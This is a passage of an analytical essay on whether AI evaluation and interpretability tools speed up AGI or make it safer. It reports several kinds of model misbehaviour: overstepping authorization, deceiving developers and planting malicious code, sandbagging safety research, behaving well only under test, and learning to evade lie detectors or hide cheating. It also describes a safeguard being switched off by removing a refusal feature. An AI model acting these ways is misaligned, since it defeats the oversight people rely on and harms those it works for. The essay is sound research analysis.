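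Nobody can observe when the tool would otherwise have appeared, which weakens this test. A team can at least ask competitors' former employees, look for similar unpublished work, and check whether customers would pay for the tool. The team should also distrust its own answer if it thinks the safety benefits are unique and the dangerous uses are inevitable.

### Whether the gain spreads to other abilities

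A controlled experiment can show whether a method improves only the skill its developers care about or makes models better at many things, provided the experiment also measures skill at AI research.

Testing a technique in one field isn't enough to rule out capability benefits. Adversarial training made image classifiers less accurate, but Hendrycks and Mazeika mention later work in which it improved the overall performance of language models. Somebody who had tested only image classifiers would have missed this benefit.

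Researchers also need to consider everything they publish alongside the method, such as data, software and ways of running models more cheaply. They can sometimes withhold the part that spreads most easily, but an idea is much harder to withhold because competitors may work it out just from hearing that it succeeded. A test lasting a few months can catch the obvious uses, but it may miss one that becomes valuable only when models improve.

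### Who gets the tool first

A tool can protect people or endanger them depending on who gets it first. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws and an AI tool can find 90 of them. If the program's maintainers get the tool a month early and fix all 90, attackers who get it later won't find any flaws with it. If everyone gets it on the same day, attackers can exploit the flaws until the maintainers fix them.

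Bostrom made a similar point about nanotechnology in 2002, when he argued that defences should be in place before many independent groups could attack. Once many people have a technology, it is very hard to stop it from spreading further.

A monopoly on a technology can delay its spread. Nielsen's example is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips. The United States pressed ASML to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen thought competitors might need well over a decade to copy its technology. Few AI tools are that hard to copy. A company that shares a tool only with defenders also has to decide who counts as a defender, and it may leave out the small hospitals and poor countries that need protection most.

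### Whether the tool favours defence

In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink and colleagues turned Bostrom's idea into a principle for governments, companies and research funders. The principle is to delay technologies that increase risk and bring forward three kinds that reduce it. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the idea but keeps the three kinds.

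| Kind | What it does | Examples from Sandberg | A possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Changes the risky technology itself | Carbon capture at power stations; locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons | Training that stops a model from helping to make a virus |
| Defensive technology | Reduces the harm without changing the risky technology | Seat belts and airbags | Software that screens orders for dangerous DNA |
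| Substitute technology | Gives the same benefit with less risk | Solar power instead of coal | A forecasting system that can't act on its own |

People can speed up a substitute on purpose, as they did with solar power. The price of solar panels fell by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubled, so early buyers made panels cheaper for later buyers.

Sandberg argues that the approach works best when a technology acts directly on the danger and people can easily agree on whether it works. His clearest example is new encryption that a quantum computer can't break, because engineers know the threat and can prepare before it arrives. He expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. This is a serious limitation for AI, because the biological knowledge a model needs to screen DNA orders may also help the people whose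 orders it is supposed to stop.

Inventors and officials have often been wrong about the effects of a technology. Hiram Maxim said his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers translated it and used it to help design a stealth bomber.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related approach called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which aims to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. *Differential technology development* includes delaying dangerous technologies, but defensive acceleration emphasizes building good ones, which a single funder can do without anyone's permission.

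Sandberg sees this independence as an advantage because one group's good judgement can be enough, just as one group's mistake can be dangerous. If ten funders independently consider a valuable defensive tool, and each has an 80% chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is still an 89% chance that at least one will fund it. But this helps only if the tool really is defensive, since ten independent funders are just as likely to fund a dangerous tool that looks like a good one.

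The online essay *Beyond Defensive Technology* raises the possibility of technologies that work only when used for defence. For example, an AI that searches for security flaws could run only on code whose owner had given permission, and report only to that owner. This would help as long as the developer kept control of the model, but anyone with a copy might remove the restriction.

### Whether any decision would change

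A safety tool has to change what somebody does. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks that needed a code. Sandberg notes that the armed forces resented the locks, were slow to install them, and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. If so, the locks worked but made almost no difference.

The people who pay for a test of an AI model should write down in advance which results would make them delay a release, add safeguards or stop training. If no result would, the test has little direct value, though publishing the results might still influence governments.

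How much a safety test reduces risk depends on how the company responds to a bad result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next model has a dangerous flaw that only a new test would find, and a 10% chance that releasing a model with that flaw would cause a catastrophe. If the company always holds the model back after a bad result, the test cuts the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. If it holds the model back only half the time, the reduction is half a point. If it releases the model regardless, the test doesn't change the risk.

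A tool can also change decisions for the worse. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss the worry that safety work could give companies a false sense of security and lead them to release models sooner. They thought this was a problem to watch for in future, because many companies then had no credible safety work that could reassure them. A company that does a lot of testing is more exposed to this problem, especially if it treats a pass as permission to release and a failure as only the start of a discussion.

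This test can miss research that becomes useful only in a crisis, when officials need a solution and choose from whatever already exists. A method for detecting anomalies might change no decision for ten years and then become a legal requirement within weeks of an accident. So researchers should be able to describe a future decision that their work could change, even if nobody is ready to make it yet.

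### Nielsen's doubts about sorting technologies

Nielsen doubts that people can reliably sort technologies into helpful and harmful ones. When he discussed difficult cases with well-informed people, many told him the answer was obvious, but they disagreed about what it was. Some said brain-computer interfaces were obviously defensive because they might help people keep up with AI, while others said they were obviously offensive because a company or government might use them to control people.

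Even vaccines can help an attacker, since a government planning to use a biological weapon could vaccinate its own soldiers first. Nielsen still thinks vaccines protect people on balance. Opinion is more evenly split on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Bostrom listed some forms of it as a danger, while others hope it will limit the damage from climate change.

He accepts that some cases are clear, such as fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft, but these are familiar technologies with effects that engineers can observe. Differential technological development is supposed to help with new technologies and their effects over many years, where people's judgement is worst. He found it tempting to give up on such long-range predictions and respond to problems only when they are close or well understood.

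Waiting is also risky, because some defences take years to build. Nielsen instead recommends regular reviews by independent people with different backgrounds, and wonders whether prediction markets could help. An AI tool that passes one review should therefore be reviewed again. A tool that is safe to publish while models are weak might become dangerous two years later, when an agent can use it without human help.

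His objection is stronger against giving a whole field a label such as "defensive" than against comparing one tool with a stated alternative, for named users, over a year or two. People may still disagree about the result of such a comparison, but they can see which assumption they disagree about.

### A break-even rule

Someone who has estimated a tool's benefits and side effects still needs a way to compare them. One way is to work out how far the tool could bring AGI forward before the lost preparation cancelled the benefit:

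break-even days = 365 × risk removed by the tool ÷ risk added by losing a year

Suppose a tool cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, and each year of lost preparation adds 2 points. The tool is worth having only if it brings AGI forward by less than three months. These figures and those in the table are invented.

| Risk removed by the tool | A lost year adds 0.5 points | A lost year adds 1 point | A lost year adds 2 points | A lost year adds 4 points |
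|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 73 days | 37 days | 18 days | 9 days |
| 0.5 points | 365 days | 183 days | 91 days | 46 days |
| 1 point | 730 days | 365 days | 183 days | 91 days |

People who disagree about the value of preparation can still agree on whether a tool is helpful. If it removes 0.5 percentage points of risk and brings AGI forward by a week, it passes under every estimate considered here of the harm from losing a year of preparation. If it removes the same amount of risk but brings AGI forward by four months, whether it passes depends on which estimate is right.

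Shah's rule gives a rough estimate of how many days a method brings AGI forward. Suppose leading models gain 12 points a year on a broad test of AI research, and a new method adds one point. If every leading developer adopts it, AGI arrives about a month sooner, which is within the 91-day limit. A method that adds four points brings AGI forward by about four months, which exceeds the limit. The estimate should be lower if companies would soon have found the method anyway or if only some of them use it, and higher if the method also speeds up later research.

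The most likely figure can mislead when there is a small chance of a large side effect. Suppose a tool has an 80% chance of bringing AGI forward by 20 days and a 20% chance of bringing it forward by 500. The average is 116 days, so the tool fails the 91-day limit even though it will probably bring AGI forward by only 20. The benefit needs to be averaged too. If a tool that would remove 0.5 points of risk has only a 40% chance of working, its average benefit is 0.2 points and its limit falls to about 37 days.

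The rule assumes that losing time adds risk. Someone who thinks a later AGI would be more dangerous, perhaps because a less careful country would build it, would count the lost time as a benefit. They need to defend that view separately, because it would justify almost any acceleration and has little to do with the tool.

The benefits of several tools can't always be added together, because they may overlap. If two tests each remove 0.5 points of risk by finding the same flaw, using both still removes only 0.5 points, and the second test may also take time away from preparation.

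## Evaluation tools

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, such as break into a computer network, or of what it tends to do, such as lie about its work. Running one doesn't make the model more capable. Whether it makes people safer depends on how they use the results and the test tasks.

If a company has promised to guard a model more closely once it can copy itself onto other computers, it needs a test to know when to start. Without one, the company might not discover the ability until a copy is running on somebody else's machine. If the company also publishes the result, governments can find out about the danger before an accident.

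The same test could bring AGI closer. A good score may persuade investors to spend more on AI, and engineers can use the score to see which of their changes work. If the scoring is automated, they can also train models on the tasks.

### Christiano's case for publishing

In 2023 Christiano argued that testers should publish far more about what language models can do. He wrote at the request of ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous abilities and later became METR. He had helped start the team, so he was hardly neutral. He wanted testers to share their tasks, the scores, and descriptions of where agents did well or badly. He also favored publishing small improvements in agent design when testers couldn't easily separate them from the results. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of publishing were five to ten times larger than the harm from acceleration.

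Christiano thought most of the benefit would come from stopping people from underestimating AI. A company that thinks its model is weak won't spend much on protecting it from theft. Even a careful company might wrongly assume that its model can't distinguish a test from real use. Governments respond to dangerous abilities when they know about them, and better information makes reckless policies harder to defend. He expected this to matter most over the following few years, when the main danger was that AI would take people by surprise.

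He had several reasons to think that acceleration would do less harm than this. Companies were already expanding so fast that they were running short of chips and trained scientists, so getting more people excited would add little. People who built language models already had a good intuitive understanding of them, so published results mostly informed outsiders. Recent progress had come mainly from larger models and more efficient training, neither of which required detailed knowledge of what models were good at.

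Christiano also thought that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. Suppose they cut a 10% risk of catastrophe by a fifth, or two percentage points. On his ratio, the acceleration would add between 0.2 and 0.4 points. If each lost year of preparation adds one point of risk, that equals AGI arriving 73 to 146 days sooner. These figures are for a broad improvement in everyone's understanding of AI. A single benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) might contribute a hundredth of that improvement. It would then remove 0.02 points of risk, so it would be worth having only if it brought AGI forward by less than about a week.

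Christiano's point about where progress comes from has held up least well. In 2023, a developer who learned that models were bad at repairing software often had to wait for a bigger model. Developers now train agents directly on scored software tasks, so they can use a detailed account of what agents get wrong to decide what to train them on. Publishing tasks is therefore riskier than Christiano assumed, though this change matters much less for publishing scores.

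### What safety researchers thought

Ajeya Cotra, who then ran a grants programme at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, wanted to fund benchmarks for AI agents. She expected the benchmarks to shorten timelines, but thought this was worth it to convince people that powerful AI might be close and to help companies tie precautions to measured abilities. She worried about Conjecture's problem, in which one group goes ahead because it has misjudged the risk, so in September 2023 she asked 47 senior people working on catastrophic risk from AI whether the programme would do more good than harm.

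Of the 30 who replied, 11 were positive, 14 leaned positive, one leaned negative, and four had no idea. Many found the question hard, and 11 said their first instinct was to feel torn.

If all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, the 25 supporters would still have been a small majority of the 47. The choice of whom to survey is a bigger weakness than the missing replies. Cotra tried to include academics, company researchers, policy specialists and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but someone else might have drawn up a different list. She was also married to Christiano, which she disclosed, and ARC Evals couldn't apply for the money.

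The survey asked people to ignore other uses of Cotra's time and money. Kokotajlo was as confident in the programme as he ever was about AI strategy, but he thought there was about a 50% chance that she could put her time and money to better use.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was one of the four with no idea. He worried that evaluations would miss the real problems and give people a false sense of security. Even if the evaluations worked, he saw no workable plan for what to do if a model proved dangerous. Developers might train the model until the warning signs disappeared. He would rather have put the effort into hard limits on AI capabilities straight away. Evaluations could help set and enforce such limits, but he didn't expect people to use them that way.

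Oliver Habryka leaned positive, but he thought it would be bad to fund a $5 million project that trained a leading model on a large variety of games. He thought it would probably be good to fund smaller training runs costing less than $1 million. He worried that money meant for measuring agents would pay for making better ones.

Open Philanthropy went ahead and had given out $25 million by July 2024. It rejected proposals mainly aimed at designing better agents, which partly met Habryka's concern. It also rejected proposals to measure a model's values or its tendency to refuse harmful requests, because the programme was about how well agents could do a task when they complied. It wanted tasks from real professions, some hard enough to take an expert several hours. Success on these tasks should make a sceptic take the danger more seriously, and failure should reassure someone who was worried.

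### FrontierMath

Later events show that a test can easily become useful to the companies it is supposed to measure. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, most of which Epoch AI keeps private. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI could test any company's models, but it needed OpenAI's agreement to share the questions with another company.

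Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known who was paying. In the forum discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, someone from Epoch AI admitted that it should have insisted on being open with the mathematicians. The same person said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems.

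OpenAI said it hadn't used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 at all. Outsiders had no good way to check, because Epoch AI was still finishing the 50 held-back problems after the announcement. A promise not to train on a test also allows other uses, such as trying ten versions of a model on the problems and keeping the best.

Models then improved quickly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest group of problems in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% a few months later. OpenAI advertised a score of 98% when it launched *GPT-6 Astra*.

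Some early scores may have been too low because the test had errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 hardest problems and removed another seven, as it reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. But errors in 19 of the 50 problems can't account for a rise in scores from under 10% to 88%.

It's hard to say how much of the rise FrontierMath caused. Companies had other reasons to want models good at mathematics, and they could write their own problems. Anthropic's Fable 5 also beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored about 75%, even though OpenAI owned most of the problems, so OpenAI's access doesn't seem to have given it a lasting advantage. The effect on investment is also hard to measure, though a company that advertises its score presumably thinks customers or investors will care.

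FrontierMath gave people little advance warning, because models came close to finishing the test in the same few months that mathematicians started using them widely. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics papers on a large preprint server that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In September Epoch AI announced a replacement made up of 68 significant problems that nobody had solved by August, so nobody can leak the solutions.

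### When a test becomes a training task

An agent benchmark usually has a task, a set of tools, and a program that checks whether the agent succeeded. Developers need the same parts to train an agent by trial and error, and they call the combination a training environment. For example, a benchmark might give an agent a broken program and count how many of the program's tests pass after the repair, and a developer can use that count as the reward in training.

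By 2025 companies were selling environments like these. Three former Epoch AI researchers founded one of the sellers, Mechanize. People who know how to measure agents often also know how to build training tasks for them. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year.

Some of the features that Open Philanthropy wanted in a benchmark also make it better for training. It preferred tests on which scores would rise gradually, and suggested giving credit for partial success and including easier versions of hard tasks. These features make it easier to see a dangerous ability coming, but they also help an agent learn. An agent that would otherwise always score zero can build on the few points it gets for finding the right file. The benchmark that gives the best early warning of automated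 AI research could therefore also be good for training AI to do that research.

This supports those who worried about acceleration, but it also limits how much any one benchmark can add to it. The sum Anthropic discussed is 40 times Open Philanthropy's $25 million. If companies are willing to pay that much for training tasks, they would probably have bought or built similar tasks soon anyway. A public benchmark does the most harm when it covers a skill that no company has yet worked out how to score.

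Suppose a public benchmark of AI research tasks made every leading company's research 1% faster for a year. AGI would arrive about four days sooner by Shah's rule. If the companies would otherwise have built equally good tasks after three months, the benchmark would account for only one of those days.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

The best recent evidence that evaluations can change a decision comes from OpenAI. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on telling users what work it had done. Ray (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet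 the Bar'* that the model would go beyond what people had asked for without checking back.

These problems may be connected. An agent that gives up less easily may also be more likely to ignore a limit that keeps it from finishing a job. A test that counted only finished jobs would have shown an improvement.

The decision was costly for OpenAI. It came the day before the company's developer conference, and Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI still held the model back, though no law required it to, which counts against Soares's fear that nobody would act on a bad result.

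But the decision didn't remove much of the danger. OpenAI said it would keep using the same underlying model to build later versions, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Jain said the company wanted development to be safe inside OpenAI too, but described an "extremely high bar" for shipping a model to users. An AI could escape or speed up AI research without being released. The earlier GPT-6 Astra also stayed on the market. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra had invented identities to deceive software developers, planted malicious code, and made unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

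Jackson praised the decision but thought it was reckless to leave it to OpenAI, which profits from releasing models and whose rivals might not be as careful. He wanted governments to assess new models and decide whether companies could release them. That would make the same test more valuable, because a failure could block a release even if the company preferred to ignore the result.

Test results have slowed training as well as releases, though their effect on training is harder to separate from other causes. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described two recent signs of growing risk, a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after the incident, then held back some larger training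 runs until it had set stricter safety and security requirements. It restarted a large one on 28 August. The incident may have contributed more to the pause than the early evidence did, but that evidence gave OpenAI a reason to take the next model more seriously.

### What METR couldn't rule out

A good result can be harder to interpret than a bad one. Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. METR reviewed this conclusion in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but METR based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on their training or the safeguards around them.

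METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic had also shown METR examples that it left out of the public version, and these made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review shows why capability tests are so important now. If a model can't do much damage, it matters less that nobody can be sure of its intentions. That reassurance will disappear as models improve. Better capability tests can show when models become capable of serious damage, but they can't replace the lost reassurance. The review also supports part of what Soares said, because a company had tested its models and judged the risk low but lacked the evidence to rule out the problem that worried him.

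This also supports Christiano's view. Outsiders learned how weak the evidence was because METR saw more than the public did and then published its judgement, without giving other companies anything they could use to build a better model. Still, METR could only publish an opinion and couldn't stop Anthropic from releasing anything.

#### Models that recognise tests

Models now often seem to recognise tests. Jackson reports that GPT-6 Astra frequently appeared to recognise that it was in a simulation during the UK institute's tests. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's team, still found the results worrying because the model was unsure and attacked some targets after stating that they were real.

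In that case the model misbehaved even though it suspected a test. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test is more dangerous, because it will pass. Suppose a model oversteps its instructions in 10% of real jobs and of tests it doesn't recognise, but in only 2% of tests it does recognise. If it recognises half the tests, testers will measure a rate of 6%. If a later version recognises 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 2.8%. A company could easily mistake this drop for progress, although the model is just as dangerous in real use.

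Capability tests have a related weakness: a model could fail on purpose, as OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra doing on safety research. Testers can look for this by training the model on similar tasks or giving it better tools. A single success proves that the ability exists, but even many good answers don't prove that a model will behave well when nobody is watching.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a mixture of fixed tests, monitoring of models during training and use, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring real work has the advantage that there is no artificial situation for the model to notice, but the company may learn about a dangerous tendency only after the model has acted on it.

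### Sorting three kinds of evaluation

The evidence so far suggests that the answer depends on how the evaluation is designed. The table compares a public benchmark with an automatic score, a private test of dangerous abilities, and a test of behavioural tendencies such as deception.

| | Public benchmark | Private test of dangerous abilities | Test of tendencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can developers train on the tasks?** | Yes, as soon as they appear | Only if they own the tasks or somebody leaks them | Yes, which may hide the problem without fixing it |
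| **Who learns something new?** | Mostly people outside AI companies | The company, and governments if it tells them | The company, and the public if it publishes |
| **What decision could change?** | Investment, and sometimes government policy | Security, further training, who may use the model | Whether to release or retrain the model |
| **How could the result mislead?** | Models may have practised on the answers | Testers may not draw out the full ability | The model may recognise the test |
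| **Likely effect** | Harmful if it gives companies a new way to train AI researchers | Helpful if a bad result triggers precautions | Helpful if a failure delays release |

Private tests of dangerous abilities are the easiest evaluation tools to defend. A company can use one to find out whether its model could help somebody attack a power station, without necessarily giving anyone a better way to train the model. In Cotra's survey, the researcher Jonathan Uesato was more confident about tests like this than about general agent benchmarks, because the tests focused more on safety and had less to do with advancing AI overall. Research on these tests also seldom requires the newest models.

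AI companies most need to improve their tests of models' tendencies. These tests carry a small risk of acceleration, because an agent that follows instructions and reports honestly is also easier to sell. Some "safety" scores simply rise with capability. GPT-6.1 Astra's results were useful partly because the newer model did worse than its predecessor on the tested behaviour while improving in other ways.

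Public benchmarks vary the most in how they affect safety. One that measures how well agents design AI training runs would give companies a target they are already eager to hit. But a benchmark for software that checks compliance with treaties could be very helpful, because companies would train on it and few are likely to work on that skill otherwise. People who favour speeding up only selected capabilities want this kind of software to improve.

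#### What would change the answer

A developer that owns a private test can use it to develop its models. If OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath through an independent fund and seen only its models' scores, it couldn't have used the problems to choose between versions of a model. The 50 held-back problems offer limited protection, because OpenAI gets the questions, and a company with enough mathematicians could work out the answers. Holding back the questions too would be safer, though a company that runs the test on its own computers could still record them.

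How much detail testers publish also matters. A government needs to know that an agent can now break into a well-defended network in most attempts, but not the eight points at which the other attempts failed, which an engineer would want to know. Christiano favoured sharing detailed descriptions of agents' weaknesses. That made sense when few companies could do much with them, but testers should now show such descriptions to governments and independent reviewers before deciding whether to publish them.

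Tests of a model's tendencies become less useful once developers train on them. If a model lies about its work in a test, the company will want to train it to stop. It should then check the result with different tests that the training team has never seen, preferably run by someone else. Otherwise it can't tell whether the model has become more honest or has only learned to recognize that test, which is close to what Soares feared.

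Habryka's condition still makes sense, but a $5 million training project would add much less to the market now, when one company is considering spending $1 billion, than it would have in 2023. A funder would now do better to ask whether the project would produce a new way to score or train something, because that could speed up the whole field even if the project were cheap.

The most important factor in the last two designs is whether the company has committed to acting on a bad result. For example, it could promise to stop training if a model scores above a certain level on hacking tests, and not to resume until outsiders have checked the company's security. A regulator with the power to hold a model back would make that promise more believable, but would also give the company a reason to hide bad results. The regulator would therefore need to run some of the tests itself.

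## Interpretability tools

A model that recognises it is being tested can behave well until the test is over, but its internal state may still show that it recognised the test. Interpretability researchers build tools to read that state, and sometimes to change it.

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for features, which are patterns in these numbers that correspond to something people can name, such as a harmful request. They trace how features combine to produce an answer, and they can steer the model by adding a feature to its activations or subtracting one. The simplest tool is a probe, a small program that estimates from the activations whether one particular thing is true, for instance that the model is lying.

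### Tracing one wrong answer

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *Circuits Updates* that Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions. When they put a sentence before each question suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

The researchers traced the drop to attention, the mechanism by which a model scores each earlier word, with low-scoring words having little influence. Interactions between features that detect harm and a feature for refusal lowered the score of the correct answer. To check this explanation, they subtracted the refusal feature, and accuracy rose to 93%.

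The result was preliminary, but it shows how such tools can do harm as well as good. The researchers confirmed their explanation by switching off a safeguard, and anyone who runs a model on their own computers could try the same thing.

A newer tool describes a model's activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations and another to rebuild them from the description. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description must contain much of the same information. But this training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

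### From induction heads to new architectures

People who understand how a model works may be able to build a better one. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) looked for cases of this and found two papers on new model designs that cited Anthropic's research on induction heads as a core motivation.

An induction head is a part of a model that finds an earlier appearance of the current word and copies whatever came next. If a story mentions "Ms Okafor" and later reaches "Ms", the head makes "Okafor" more likely. Anthropic argued that this mechanism explains much of a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt.

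The best-known design to draw on this work was H3, from 2022. Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers compare each word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation for those comparisons. State space models keep a running summary instead, which takes much less computation for long texts, but they were worse at language. H3's designers tested them on two toy exercises. In one, from the induction head research, a model had to recall the symbol that had followed a marker earlier in a random string. In the other, it had to remember pairs of symbols. State space models struggled with both, so the designers built a layer that could store a symbol and compare it with later ones. Small models with the new layer came close to transformers on real text, and a version that kept two attention layers did slightly better than a transformer.

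H3's designers therefore borrowed a description of something transformers do well and a way to test for it, but they still had to invent the layer. They might have found the weakness without interpretability, because researchers had been testing neural networks on similar memory tasks since at least 2014.

Two papers from 2023 used the exercises similarly. Hyena used recall exercises to choose between versions of its design, and its small models matched transformers with 20% less training computation. Mamba used the induction exercise to explain and check its method. Its model trained on strings of 256 symbols and could still do the exercise on strings of a million.

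A rough calculation gives an upper bound on the harm. Suppose every leading company had matched Hyena's 20% reduction in computing power on its largest models. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed every eight months, and training runs grow fivefold a year, the field makes that much progress in about a month. If each lost year adds one percentage point of risk, the reduction would add about 0.08 points, and interpretability would account for only part of that. A commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study* likewise thought that the H3 paper shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction.

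The effect looks larger if interpretability includes any close look at what a model is doing. The linguist Christopher Potts takes this broader view in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* and credits studies of attention with many fundamental improvements. For example, researchers noticed that models attend heavily to the first few words of a text even when those words don't matter. But much of this is ordinary debugging, which companies would do even if no one cared about safety.

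### Training a model to beat the detector

Developers can also use a probe's output to decide what to reward in training. The model may then learn to evade the probe while keeping the behaviour it was meant to detect. Similarly, when OpenAI penalised a model for writing about cheating, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, measured when this happens. They built a set of 65,000 examples in which a model can either tell the truth or lie about something in its instructions. In one, a finance chief asks an app whether anything has gone wrong lately, and the app's log shows that it recommended unsuitable content to children. They trained a lie detector on the activations of a small Llama model, using 5% of the examples, and used it to help simulated human raters judge the rest.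 They set the scores at 2 for a lie the detector missed, 1 for the truth, and −1 for a lie it caught.

They then trained the model in two ways. With GRPO, it produced its own answers and learned from their scores. With DPO, it learned only from the existing pairs of answers.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught when rating the examples | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
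| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying rose to more than 85% of answers when the detector caught fewer than about three-quarters of lies. With DPO, it stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

The scores suggest that the GRPO model learned which lies would work. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies at random earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t points on average. This exceeds the 1 point earned by telling the truth only if t is below one third. Against the detector that caught 57% of lies, random lying would have earned 0.29 points, yet the model lied almost all the time. Cundy and Gleave found that its lies nearly always got past the detector.

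The amount of lying also depended on the penalty for drifting away from an honest starting model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while under a weak one about 90% of answers were undetected lies. With the penalty almost gone, every answer opened with the same evasive phrase about what "initial reports suggest".

The 57% detector still gave many lies from the GRPO model trained against it higher suspicion scores than it gave true answers. A stricter setting could have caught those lies, but with more false alarms. The experiment used only one set of examples and models with at most eight billion parameters. Lie detectors tend to work better on larger models, but larger models may also learn to evade them faster.

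### The 2026 dispute over guiding training

In February 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire proposed that this sort of training become routine. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a model that trains on mathematics problems solved in pirate-speak and gets better at mathematics, but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire wants to break each training update into features, keep the ones for mathematics and drop the pirate ones. Simply blocking the pirate features fails because the model learns the same thing another way, so Goodfire is looking for methods that don't work against what the training data rewards.

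Its main example is *Features as Rewards* (2026), a method for reducing false claims. A probe flags a claim the model probably made up, the model retracts or corrects it, and other probes grade the attempt. The grading probes read a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training can't raise its grade by changing its own activations. Goodfire reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the flagging probe could still detect false claims in the trained model.

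But a frozen copy isn't enough by itself. Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model, and the model in training still learned to write lies that got past it. The results may differ because Cundy and Gleave's simulated raters preferred an undetected lie to the truth, whereas Goodfire's model could earn the reward honestly.

Critics call training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique". One commenter on *Goodfire and training on interpretability* argued that choosing among the features people understand pushes the unwanted behaviour into parts of the model they don't understand. Others want to keep interpretability as an independent check, like an exam that students haven't seen.

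Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defended the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). All training pushes a model towards some imperfect measure of what people want, and he saw no basic reason to allow measures of its behaviour but forbid measures of its activations. Some things may be much easier to specify using activations, such as whether a model behaved well only because it thought someone was watching. He was more worried about developers who keep retraining the probe as the model changes, since this may make the model unreadable to any probe.

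Nanda also thought companies wouldn't adopt the technique soon because it would be very awkward to add to their training systems. A commenter estimated that adding it would take a few days. Nanda conceded that the simplest version, which adds a probe's score to the reward, would be only "fairly annoying". Another critic predicted that companies would use any method that seemed to stop cheating unless somebody had already proved that the method made models hide things. Nanda replied that outsiders could easily run an experiment to test this, and that he would probably assign it to a junior researcher.

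I agree with Nanda about the research and with the critics about its use. Cundy and Gleave ran the kind of experiment that some critics would discourage, and their results show that the outcome depends on details developers can measure, though a company in a hurry may not measure them.

Goodfire suggests using fast tools during training and saving slower, different ones for the final audit. This would help only if the audit tools could detect a model that evades the training tools, but many current tools rely on the same assumptions about how models store information.

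### Whether to publish

Hobbhahn and Chan thought publishing interpretability research was good unless it advanced capabilities more than alignment. Alignment will probably need many people to build on one another's work, and newcomers can't learn from documents shared only within a small circle. But better tools are likely to help with both safety and capabilities, most readers in machine learning care more about capabilities, and nobody can make a published finding secret again. They also warned that a few findings will do most of the good or harm, so a series of harmless papers is little evidence that the next one will be harmless.

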